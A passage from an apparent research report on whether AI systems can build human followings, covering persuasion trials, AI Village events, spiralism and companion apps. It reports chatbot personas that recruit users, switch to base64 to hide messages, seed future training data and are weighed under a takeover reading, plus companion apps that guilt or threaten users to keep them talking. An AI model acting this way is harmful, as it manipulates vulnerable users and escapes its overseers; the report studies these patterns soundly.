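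In the same study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text chat with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Those who talked with the AI gave an average of 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

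These results may not carry over to leading a group. The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. When the researchers limited one to the speed and message length of a human, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. An organizer also has to notice when someone stops turning up and find out why, and giving people more facts doesn't help with that. Success at changing opinions also doesn't show that a system can get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and on behavior.

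These figures all describe the effects that remain after contact stops. An organizer would keep talking to its followers, and repeated contact could maintain or build effects that would otherwise fade. The nearest test is the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot covertly made arguments about universal basic income. The effect did not clearly grow from week to week. But the chatbot found an opening in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the topic, so the trial is better evidence of how rarely such openings arise than of what frequent repetition would do.

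Even though this effort was restrained, participants whose chatbot made the arguments were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. An AI organizer that kept steering conversations back to its cause might lose members faster than it persuaded them.

### What the trials leave out

Each trial measures something a following needs, but none of them measures a following:

| Trial | People | Contact with the AI system | Largest sacrifice measured |
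|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 | One session, or 21 over four weeks | Part of a £5 bonus (to be reported separately) |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | About five minutes a day for four weeks | None |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 | One conversation | A bonus of about $3 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 | One or more short conversations | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 6,923 | One or more short conversations | A bonus of £1 |

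Participants talked to the AI system alone, so they could not recruit a friend, see what others had given, or feel that they were letting anyone down by leaving. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their one-to-one design only partly addresses the manipulation of groups.

Attendance is a very weak sign of loyalty when participants are paid. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 91% of the people who began the month of conversations reached the final session, but they were earning £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week. The 77,000-person study has a better indicator, because participants earned their fee after two exchanges with the chatbot but stayed for seven on average. The extra exchanges were voluntary and show interest in the conversation, but they don't show that participants would return a month later without pay.

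A month is also a short time in which to test whether a following lasts. Among the workshop guests Barker studied who joined the Unification Church, it took up to two years to see who would stay. And giving up £1 of a bonus received the same day is barely a sacrifice.

### How many people a trial would need

A trial has to count devoted participants, because there may be very few of them and an average can hide them. If average separation distress rises by 6 points on a 100-point scale, everyone may have become slightly sadder, or 6 people in 100 may have gone from no distress to extreme distress. Only the second result would suggest that a following could form.

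Suppose that a share p₁ of people become devoted to one system and p₂ to another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For 1% against 2%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

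Distinguishing a share of 0.1% from one of 0.2% requires about 23,500 participants per group, roughly ten times as many as distinguishing 1% from 2%. The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the shares, so a difference ten times smaller multiplies the result by 100, but the rest of the formula shrinks about tenfold.

The trials that lasted long enough for people to become devoted were too small to reliably detect a small increase in how many did. Kirk and colleagues had 394 to 402 people at each strength. With 400 per group, a system that doubled the share of devoted users from 1% to 2% would produce about eight such people instead of four, and the trial would detect this increase only about a fifth of the time. The share would have to reach about 4% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Akbulut and colleagues had more than 3,000 people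 per condition, which is enough to distinguish 1% from 2%, but each person had only one conversation, which is too little for anyone to become devoted.

A trial would need fewer participants if it recruited people who already care about the cause. If 10% of them became devoted under one organizer and 20% under another, 200 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. The result would apply only to people who were already interested, but a real organizer would also approach those people first.

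Putting people into groups raises the required number of participants again, because members influence one another, so each provides less independent evidence. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members are. With groups of 25 and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.2, which raises the required sample from 200 people to 440, or 18 groups. In a successful following ρ could be much higher, since a few committed members may persuade the rest.

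### A trial of whole communities

Within the ethical limits set out earlier, a trial that randomized whole communities would come closest to measuring a following. In the neighborhood volunteering example, each of the three conditions had 20 groups of 25 people. Members averaged 7 hours of unpaid work with an AI organizer and 4 with only a chat channel. If the standard deviation of group averages within a condition is about 4 hours, detecting that 3-hour gap takes about 28 groups per condition instead of 20. The trial would then need 84 communities and 2,100 people, fewer than Kirk and colleagues recruited.

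| Week | What happens | What the team measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team matches communities in threes and assigns them at random | Existing friendships, past volunteering, feelings about the cause |
| 1–12 | The organizers run their groups | Hours, gifts, recruits, ties between members and contacts outside |
| 4, 8 and 12 | Members get harmless requests, some with reasons and some from a stranger | How many comply |
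| 13–15 | The team phases out both kinds of organizer | Distress and activity |
| 19, 27 and 39 | Members carry on alone, or stop | Activity, and loyalty to the cause and to one another |

The team would take the last count six months after the organizers leave, because effects that looked large in the persuasion studies had mostly disappeared by then. Participants would know from the start whether their organizer was an AI system, and the team would pay them only for answering surveys.

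Human organizers vary a great deal, so if one gifted person ran all 28 human-led groups, the trial would compare the AI system with that person rather than with human organizers in general. It would be better to have 14 organizers run two groups each, with the same scheduling software as the AI system and a bonus for doing well. Hackenburg and colleagues offered their human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000, which makes it harder to argue that the humans lost for lack of effort.

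The team could also use a steering vector to make half of the AI organizers moderately warm and leave the others neutral. That would begin to test whether attachment leads to obedience. With only 14 groups in each condition, the trial could detect a difference of about 4 hours per member but would probably miss anything smaller.

Showing that an AI organizer achieves at least a quarter of a human organizer's gain is much harder than showing that it does better than no organizer. If the true figure were 3/8, as in the example, a trial would need about 160 groups per condition, or 12,000 people in all, to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the figure is above a quarter. A first trial should therefore test whether groups do more with an AI organizer than with only a chat channel, and whether any of that gain lasts after the organizer leaves.

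## Counting the people AI systems have gathered in public

Outside the laboratory, AI systems have drawn people to a park, a charity appeal and an online quasi-religion. These cases had no random assignment, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. But the people were unpaid, so money doesn't explain their participation as it might in a paid trial.

### The AI Village

AI Digest runs the AI Village, a project that gives several AI agents their own computers, internet access, and a shared chat that visitors can join. In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. They then set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 people came to the event in San Francisco on June 18, after 26 days of preparation. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3.

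People helped at almost every stage. The staff hinted that a story alone was a modest goal, and the idea of a 100-person event came from Twitter. The agents sent eight emails to venues in 26 days, and the one venue they negotiated with cost $7,500, which they did not have. On day 20 the staff told them to give up and pick a park. A visitor to the chat offered to phone venues for them, and someone else told them their sign-up form was broken. The staff also provided a livestreamer.

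Larissa Schiavo volunteered to host the event after one of the agents asked on Twitter for a facilitator. This is the clearest case in the project of a person doing real work because an AI system asked, though the novelty of the event may have attracted her more than the agent did.

The agents were bad at some basic parts of organizing, such as keeping track of members, and an organizer that can't do that will struggle to retain them. The o3 agent invented a mailing list of 93 people, and all four agents then spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

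In June 2026 AI Digest gave newer models six days to complete a similar task. More than 70 people signed up, and 15 attended according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and labeled as possibly inaccurate. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 took part. Claude Fable 5 helped with the preparations but missed the event because Anthropic had suspended access to the model under a US export control directive. Schiavo, now officially assigned to help, found the venue, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and hosted the evening.

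The newer models had much less time, so the results do not show that they were worse at attracting people. Sign-ups reached 37 after AI Digest's own newsletter went out, so many of the guests probably knew the project already. AI Digest does not report how many of the 23 guests from 2025 came back in 2026. It mentions an "encore picnic" after the first event but gives no attendance figure. Without a count of returning guests, the turnout shows only that some people were curious enough to come for an evening.

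The agents ran another charity campaign in 2026, for Doctors Without Borders. In updates on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), one of the agents, reported $65 from two donors on the project's 367th day and $115 from three donors on its 371st. These totals are from partway through the campaign, so they can't be compared with the $2,000 from 2025. The updates also give the number of donors, which is a better measure of a following than the amount raised because a single wealthy visitor could give $2,000.

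### Audiences that belong partly to a human

Truth Terminal, an AI account on X, became known in 2024 for promoting a mock religion based on an obscene internet meme. Someone else created a crypto token with the same theme, the account endorsed it, and traders bought it. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) relays a report by the writer Ed Prideaux that a self-generated AI religion of this kind was attracting devotees and had its own traded token.

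Traders can buy the token without any devotion, simply because they expect to sell it for more later. Once they own it, they also profit from spreading the religion, so enthusiastic posts are weak evidence of belief. Most of the money probably came from speculation, but prices and follower counts can't show how many followers were sincere. Counting the crypto wallets that hold the token would not help much either, because one trader can own many wallets.

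A better method is to see who stays once the token stops making people money. Suppose 1,000 people post about the religion every week while the token's price is rising, and 50 still do six months after the price has fallen by 90%. At most 5% of the original group would look like lasting followers, and some of those may be waiting for the price to recover. Testers could also look separately at people who never owned the token.

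Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, chose its training material and screened its posts, so part of its appeal was Ayrey's work. Ayrey could have estimated how large a part by letting the model post without screening, apart from a filter for dangerous content, in randomly chosen weeks and comparing how people responded in those weeks and in the screened ones.

The audience for the Architect, a chatbot with a mystical persona, existed before the chatbot did. *Spiralware*, by the psychiatrist Pollak, reports that the entrepreneur and mystic Robert Edward Grant introduced it to his roughly 700,000 Instagram followers in early 2025. It began as a free custom version of ChatGPT and is now a premium feature of Gaia, a streaming service. In May 2026, Grant led a paid pilgrimage to Stonehenge, Glastonbury and other British sites. Videos of these gatherings show participants standing around a phone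 while the Architect gives ritual instructions.

Those participants paid to travel, met one another and carried out an AI system's instructions, which is closer to a following than anything in the AI Village. But many of them might have gone on a pilgrimage with Grant anyway. To separate the Architect's influence from Grant's, testers would need to compare otherwise similar trips with and without the Architect, and see whether people also follow its instructions when Grant is absent.

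Gaia's figures are hard to interpret because they count prompts rather than people. The company claims members sent more than two million prompts in the first 60 days of its AI guides, or about 33,000 a day. If a typical user sends 20 prompts on each day they use the guides, that is only about 1,700 people a day.

### A religion of bots

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. According to Hyde's *Prophet bots* (2026), it had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days. An agent called RenBot soon announced a religion, Crustafarianism, and other agents joined in.

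Almost all of the apparent believers were bots, because the site lets people watch but not take part. According to Michigan Public (2026), people create the agents, can give them personalities, and then upload them. An agent's conversion may therefore reflect its owner's instructions, though the owner may not know about it. The 1.5 million accounts had produced about 62,000 posts, so at most about 4% of them had posted, though others may have commented.

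### How spiralism developed

Spiralism had no owner or famous founder to supply an audience. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes people whose chatbots took on named personas during long conversations, claimed to be self-aware, and encouraged the users to spread the word. Lopez calls them "spiral personas" because they kept returning to the spiral as a symbol of consciousness, growth and unity among AIs. Lopez divides a typical case into five stages:

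1. In April 2025, the user reports that their chatbot has "awakened". In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a "seed", a prompt that other people shared for this purpose.
2. In May, the user introduces the persona on forums about AI sentience, usually with a long manifesto that the chatbot wrote. The user's posts about other interests fade out.
3. In June, the two begin a project. They may spread seeds, save a description of the persona so that it can reappear in another model, start a forum or campaign for AI rights.
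4. In July, the chatbot writes nearly all of the user's posts. Some personas hold long conversations with one another while their users copy the messages back and forth.
5. In August, many users lose interest or break away, often because the chatbot has told them an obvious lie.

The months given are for a typical case, and Lopez notes that the timing and order vary. The original post calls projects "very consistent", but CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which Lopez wrote in March 2026, puts them at about 30% of cases, which is still a high rate for something that takes so much effort.

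Some users may have come close to obedience in Weber's sense. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, a simple encoding that people can't read without decoding it. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were passing on. If so, they were copying text on the chatbot's behalf without knowing why, though copying takes little effort. Another encoded message contained a posting schedule and roles for new recruits. CivAI does not report that anyone carried out this plan.

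Lopez traces most cases to GPT-4o. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, but Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and then a sudden rise at the start of April. An update on March 27 therefore seems a more likely cause of the rise than the widely blamed "sycophantic" version, which came out in late April. ChatGPT's ability to remember past chats also arrived after the rise began, on April 10, though OpenAI may have been testing it earlier. The timing of the cases is based on what users posted and later recalled, so it may be off by a week or two, which could change which update seems responsible.

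Lopez cites an estimate that GPT-4o handled 65% of ChatGPT queries, so it would have started most of the cases even if every version of ChatGPT were equally likely to start one. If it started 90% of them, for example, the odds that a case began with GPT-4o would be about five times as high as its share of use predicts. That would be a strong association, but much weaker than the 90% figure suggests without accounting for use.

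Other models could also produce these personas. Users moved theirs to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, and Lopez later induced similar behavior in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), Gemma's training data ended in August 2024, before spiralism became popular. The model could not have learned the behavior from spiralist posts, so at least some of what produces it must already have been in the training data.

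### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

Lopez looked through hundreds or thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded cases by hand to avoid the risk of an AI assistant sabotaging the work. Lopez found 115 confirmed cases, including people who were not delusional, and used them to estimate a total of 2,000 to 10,000 cases, with little confidence in either number.

In August 2026, The Verge published *AI bots started a religion — humans immediately followed*. According to TechRepublic's summary, Lopez thought spiralism had reached roughly 10,000 cases at some point in 2025, on five platforms including Reddit and Discord. That figure matches the top of the earlier range and implies about 86 undiscovered cases for each confirmed one. The bottom of the range implies about 16.

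The true number could also be far outside the range, because Lopez could only find people who posted in public. A reader of the original post pointed out that most people write little or nothing online. If the same is true of people with spiral personas, a million could be affected, but a few thousand is more plausible if the personas turn people into frequent posters. Lopez thought around 30% of the accounts were new, which fits the idea that the personas lead people to post more, but some of the owners may have had older accounts under other names.

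Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution could work here. Two teams would search for cases independently and see how many they both found:

estimated total = (cases found by team A × cases found by team B) ÷ cases found by both

If one team found 115 cases, the other found 100, and 5 were on both lists, the estimate would be 115 × 100 ÷ 5 = 2,300. This assumes that every case is equally easy to find. But both teams would tend to find the most active accounts, so the true total would probably be higher. The estimate would also leave out people who never post.

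Even 10,000 cases would be only about 1 in 19,000 users, or 0.005%, based on the figure Lopez cites of 190 million people using ChatGPT each day. That is a tenth of the 0.05% that McArthur used to imagine half a million AI worshippers. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* estimates a rate of a similar order of magnitude for a different problem, with between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 people developing AI psychosis each year, depending on how strictly it is defined. The rate of spiralism among people who have long, personal conversations with chatbots must be higher than 1 in 19,000, but nobody outside the companies knows how many such people there are.

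### Whether spiralists formed a community

The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes Rolling Stone's finding that believers were connecting on Reddit and Discord, many of them working together to spread their message. Lopez also found that users had created their own forums and chat servers, often after moderators elsewhere removed their posts.

The number of replies on these forums probably exaggerates how well the members knew one another. Two people who exchange fifty long messages may only be copying and pasting what their chatbots wrote. One user joked about this. A measure of ties between members would have to count only the conversations people had in their own words.

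Spiralists also seem to have had few readers. In the blog post *A Religion With No Church*, which draws on The Verge's report, Brinsa (2026) notes that many accounts attracted little or no engagement. Some posts seemed to be written more for the training data of future models than for people, and Lopez had already found manifestos with that explicit purpose. Such posts could influence a later model even if no person read them, but they would not add anyone to a following.

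The evidence on persistence is a little better. Lopez reported in March 2026 that about half of the accounts under observation had stopped posting about the Spiral since August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o (it restored the model within days). Posts about spiralism dropped sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o again in February 2026, according to TechRepublic. But in August Lopez said about half of the accounts in the original collection were still active and devoted to the topic.

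Half is a high survival rate after roughly a year. About half of Barker's workshop guests who joined the Unification Church left in the first year, even though they had given up far more to join. However, Barker followed everyone who attended a workshop, whereas Lopez found people because they were already posting a great deal. Someone who posted about an awakened chatbot for two days and then stopped was much less likely to be included in Lopez's collection, so the survival rate from a first "awakening" could be far below half.

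### What users thought they were doing

Lopez offers several interpretations of spiralism and says more than one may be true. The personas may be something like friends who want company, rights and some continuity between conversations. They may be accidental parasites, patterns of text that happen to make people spread them and that feed those people's false beliefs and inflated sense of status. Or the models may be preparing for a takeover by gathering devoted helpers, hiding their communications and planting ideas in future training data. Lopez considers accidental parasitism the most likely.

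Little evidence so far supports the takeover reading. Lopez describes the personas' plans for replacing civilization as very silly and not especially realistic, though the personas seemed too earnest for "role-play" to be quite the right term. One commenter traced much of the personas' style to internet horror fiction, such as the SCP Foundation, a collaborative writing project. A model trained on thousands of such stories may continue one when a user supplies the opening. Lopez thought that most users took spiralism at least somewhat seriously, although people can also enjoy taking part in a story without believing it.

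The commenter nostalgebraist objected that Lopez analyzes the texts closely but says very little about what users believe. Someone who thinks a sentient being is trapped and needs help has an obvious reason to post on its behalf. That would be misguided altruism, which the word "parasite" obscures. Nostalgebraist compared the post to an account of Christianity as a strange kind of text that makes people build large halls and read it aloud to one another, without any mention that Christians think it is true.

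Lopez replied that the users' motives don't settle whether the personas harm them, since an infected ant might feel happy too. Lopez also did not want to psychoanalyze strangers or expose them to hostile attention. Lopez thought that many of the users acted partly out of a sense of importance that the chatbot had encouraged. Other commenters suspected that this sense of importance usually came first and the chatbot only reinforced it. Another commenter defended leaving beliefs out, arguing that a text can spread equally well whether it is true or false. Nostalgebraist answered that the truth may not matter, but predicting which texts will spread requires knowing why people choose to pass them on.

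For an evaluator, nostalgebraist's objection is the more important point. Two users may post equally often, but what they would do next, and what would make them stop, depends on what they believe. Interviews and experiments could help to tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Misguided altruism | Users stop when they become convinced that the chatbot is not suffering |
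| Role-play | Users stop when taking part costs them money or friends |
| Accidental parasitism | The versions that spread fastest are those that best prompt users to share them, even when users end up worse off |
| Deliberate strategy | A model seeks more helpers after it learns that its developer plans to retire it |

At least one account fits altruism or sincere belief better than role-play. CivAI quotes a user who spent six months thinking that ChatGPT might be conscious. The user lost this belief after Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged ChatGPT's claims and ChatGPT retracted them. Lopez cautions that the retraction may also have been an attempt to please.

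### Douglas's predictions

If spiralism behaves like a parasite, biology should help predict what it does next. Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* argues that the parasite is the underlying pattern of information and the persona is only a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincere and kind while the pattern that produces it harms people.

Biologists expect a parasite that depends on a long relationship with its host to do less damage than one that can spread without the host. By analogy, a persona that survives through private conversations needs a user who functions well enough to keep coming back. One that spreads through public posts needs the user only until the posts are up, and one that spreads through training data needs even less. Douglas makes four predictions:

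- Distinct variants will appear, each suited to one way of spreading, such as private relationships or public posts.
- Useful behaviors, such as seeking continuity and campaigning for AI rights, will persist, while decorative features such as spirals will change more easily.
- If companies suppress the personas, versions that are harder to detect will appear within months.
- Very mild cases will become more common and very harmful ones will keep appearing, while those in between will become rarer. Douglas is unsure whether the overall rate of harm will rise or fall.

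Douglas considers the first prediction the easiest to refute. Strong selection would be less likely if spiralism still looked uniform in late 2026, with the same themes and kinds of users, or if personas commonly mixed several ways of spreading. Lopez's original cases already showed some mixing, since the same user might have a romance with a persona, post seeds and write for future training data. But Douglas warns that a small movement may not go through enough rounds of copying for variants to develop by late 2026.

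Events in 2026 are weak evidence against the theory. Well-adapted personas should have moved to other models when GPT-4o disappeared, but the number of posts fell sharply. Some personas may have moved into private chats, where outsiders can't count them. Douglas also listed the frequent replacement of models as a reason the analogy might fail, because it could wipe out variants before they adapt. Developers designed the spiritual apps that Pollak surveys to attract subscribers, so although the apps look like new variants with their own audiences, they are not evidence that the personas evolved without help.

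### How to count followers

Evaluators should begin by removing bots, but deleting accounts that look automated is not enough, because one person may run ten accounts and a real person's account may contain only a chatbot's writing. A safer method is to draw a random sample of accounts and invite their holders to a short video call. If a forum has 5,000 accounts and 60 of a sample of 200 turn out to belong to different people, the best estimate is at least 1,500 people. The real number may be higher, since some people will refuse the call. Evaluators should also check whether anyone owns several accounts in the sample, though a sample will miss most of the duplicates in the full list.

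Evaluators also need a log of who helped the AI system, what they did and how long it took. For an event like the AI Village's, the log would include finding the venue, paying for it and advertising in an existing newsletter. If staff spent 40 hours helping an AI organizer attract 15 people, but could have attracted as many in the same time without it, the AI would have added nothing to attendance, even if it sent every invitation. The log should also include requests that people refused, because a long list of refusals shows how little authority the system had.

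Each count needs a denominator that fits the question. The 15 guests at the second AI Village event were about a fifth of the people who signed up, but probably a very small share of those who saw the invitation. The share of sign-ups who came gives some indication of how seriously people took their promise to attend, while the share of people who saw the invitation and came gives some indication of how attractive the event was. A study of loyalty would measure the share of guests at the first event who returned.

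Evaluators should distinguish posting from recruiting. A person can publish a hundred manifestos without bringing in anyone. If a widely used chatbot keeps producing new members directly, a movement can also grow quickly even though its members recruit no one. CivAI reports that spiral personas usually seemed to appear spontaneously, and some users were upset to find that others had the same "insights" and assumed someone had stolen them. Both observations suggest that many spiralists got their ideas from the same models rather than from one another.

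Asking members how they joined gives a rough estimate of the recruitment ratio. If a movement has stopped growing and each member recruited R others on average, then

R = 1 − (members who joined without a recruiter ÷ all members)

In the earlier example of a volunteer group, 100 of the 208 people who ever belonged had joined without a recruiter, so R was 1 − 100/208 = 0.52. If 80% of spiralists began without seeing anyone else's posts, R would be 0.2, and every 1,000 people whom chatbots drew in directly would have led to just 250 more. People may forget what they read before their chatbot "awakened", so evaluators should check members' answers against dated chat logs where members agree to share them. They should also count a recruit only if that person later did something for the cause, because people may try a seed once out of curiosity without joining.

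## Attachment to companion apps and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

Whenever a company changes or retires a chatbot, it in effect runs a rough withdrawal test on users who weren't paid to use the system and chose it themselves, often years earlier. But companies don't time or document these changes for researchers, so some are much more informative than others.

### What makes a removal informative

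Suppose a company retires a chatbot on Monday and a forum about it fills with unhappy posts on Tuesday. The forum may have been just as unhappy on Sunday, or its members may get gloomier every February. An evaluator therefore needs a measurement from before the removal, and the same two measurements from a time or group without one:

effect = (after − before) with the removal − (after − before) without it

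The reason for a removal also affects what researchers can learn from it. If a company retires a chatbot because users are leaving, more would probably have left anyway. A regulator's order is better for research because its timing has little to do with users' feelings. Advance notice makes the effect of a removal harder to measure, since people can say goodbye or move elsewhere before the date. An immediate replacement does too, because dislike of the new system is hard to separate from grief for the old one.

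Ideally, the evaluator would also follow the same people throughout, because a controversial removal brings newcomers to a forum, and indifferent members who leave don't post their views.

### Replika and Soulmate

Replika's users can treat their chatbot as a friend, partner or spouse. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Chatbots that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let users who had joined before February restore their old companions.

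De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used software to classify the tone of 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote on Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from 24 to 60. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, so the estimated effect is 12 points. The estimate is 15 points when the comparison is another Replika update, in June 2023. The negative share stayed above its old level on almost every day for nearly a month.

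This is a fairly good natural experiment, because a regulator set the timing and there are two comparisons. But the companions were still there and had begun to reject their users, so the posts may reflect rejection as much as loss.

De Freitas and colleagues took sadness as a sign of mourning, and anger and talk of refunds as signs that users had devalued the product. After the update there were about 43 sad posts a day and 30 angry ones, but the difference could be due to chance, so the posts don't show whether users reacted more like mourners or like customers who had lost something they paid for.

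A survey by De Freitas and colleagues better separates disappointment from mourning. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist, with the questions about disappointment first so that users would not express it in their answers about mourning. Users expected to be equally disappointed at losing Replika and their favorite app (75 on a 100-point scale for both), but to mourn Replika more. Its mourning score was 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. These are predictions by people recruited through Replika's official channels, who are probably fonder of it than most users.

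Users have reacted similarly to other changes. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions. Reddit posts showed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicide-related language immediately after the disruptions, and several of these reactions were worse when users had little support with the transition.

The closure of an app is a cleaner test of attachment than the loss of a feature. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, Jaime Banks studied how its users experienced the loss. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports Banks's finding that users who thought of their companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it was inseparable from the app grieved for it as dead. An evaluator who measured persistence by activity on the old app would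 have recorded zero for everyone, including users who were rebuilding their companion elsewhere.

### How companion apps hold on to users

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, so an app can use its reply to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a scripted goodbye. Two researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

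PolyBuzz did this in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, a public benefit corporation focused on wellness, never did it, which shows that an app can avoid such replies. In some replies the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in others it implied that it would suffer. The test doesn't show whether the companies wanted these replies or their models had simply learned to play clingy characters.

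To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies at random, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
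| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The paper's headline figure is that these tactics raise engagement by up to 14 times, measured in messages sent, but the control group sent almost none. The most effective reply kept users in the conversation about 80 seconds longer.

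Manipulative replies kept people talking through curiosity, not affection. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain any of the effects, though guilt may matter more to someone who has known a companion for a year than to someone who met it 15 minutes ago. Of the participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. Although the tactics held people's attention briefly, in a final experiment they also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

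Needy behavior may have different effects over months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, and 13 also shared chat excerpts. One woman's companion asked her repeatedly every morning whether she really loved him. She kept swearing that she did, and came to think that he might need company more than she did. When a man told his companion that he was tired of studying, its reply was about whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He stopped discussing his studies and asked what was worrying it.

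Chen and Hiniker call this fostering co-dependency, because users came to rely on the chatbot and also to feel responsible for it. That sense of responsibility may matter more for research on followings, because users who believe a chatbot needs looking after have a reason to act on its behalf, beyond continuing to use it for comfort.

In one of the more extreme cases, a companion based on a mentally ill character from a book threatened suicide when the user tried to break up. In another, the companion picked fights that used up the user's free messages, so the user had to pay to make peace.

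Even so, six of the 16 relationships had ended, four within three months. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had posted about their companions, and participants chose which chats to share, so the study can't show how common any of this is.

### The campaign in order

GPT-4o was a general assistant, not a companion app. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that attachment often begins by accident in ordinary use, such as when someone who wants help with a tense email starts venting about the colleague who will receive it. They also report that in the four-week ChatGPT trial, which used GPT-4o, the stated preference for confiding in an AI rose by 11.6% and the preference for confiding in a human fell by 10.3% among people assigned to personal conversations. Neither changed much among people who discussed impersonal topics.

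On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and removed GPT-4o for most users without notice. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. During GPT-5's launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Protests under the hashtag #Keep4o began within hours, and OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying users within days.

The dispute then turned to the model's behavior. In late September an OpenAI executive confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a conversation about sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had selected. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and that they hoped it would die soon. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model, and it did so on February 13. Developers could still use an older version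 through the API.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o suddenly in August and with advance notice in February. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports heavier posting in February. This is weak evidence about whether notice makes a removal easier on users, because by February they had learned from the August protest that OpenAI might back down, and they had had six months to organize.

### What the campaigners wanted

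Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read all of them and found attachment in 27%, practical dependence in 13% and both in 6%. Attached users called the model a friend or said it had a soul. One user who had named the chatbot Rui wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

Lai's counts for each category imply that most of the posts in the 13% were about feeling respected or understood, and only 55 posts (4%) were about getting work done. However, more than half of all the posts fit none of Lai's categories.

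Lai measured anger at lost choice with a list of phrases such as "can't choose" and "forced", which flagged 72 posts. Judged against the researchers' own reading, 58% of the flagged posts were correct, but the list caught only 12% of the posts the researchers had marked as expressing this anger. The researchers must have marked about 340 posts (72 × 0.583 ÷ 0.123), or 23%. If milder complaints about a sudden change are included, the share is about 45%.

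Of the 72 posts flagged for lost choice, 31% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the other posts. Expressions of grief were about equally common in both groups. Lai infers that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. That is plausible, but some of the correlation may arise because the word lists for lost choice and rights overlap. A post containing "removed without consent", for example, counts as both, because "consent" is on the rights list.

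Wu covered a much longer period, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, did the coding. About 40% of the usable posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could have two. The categories don't match Lai's exactly, but the order is the same:

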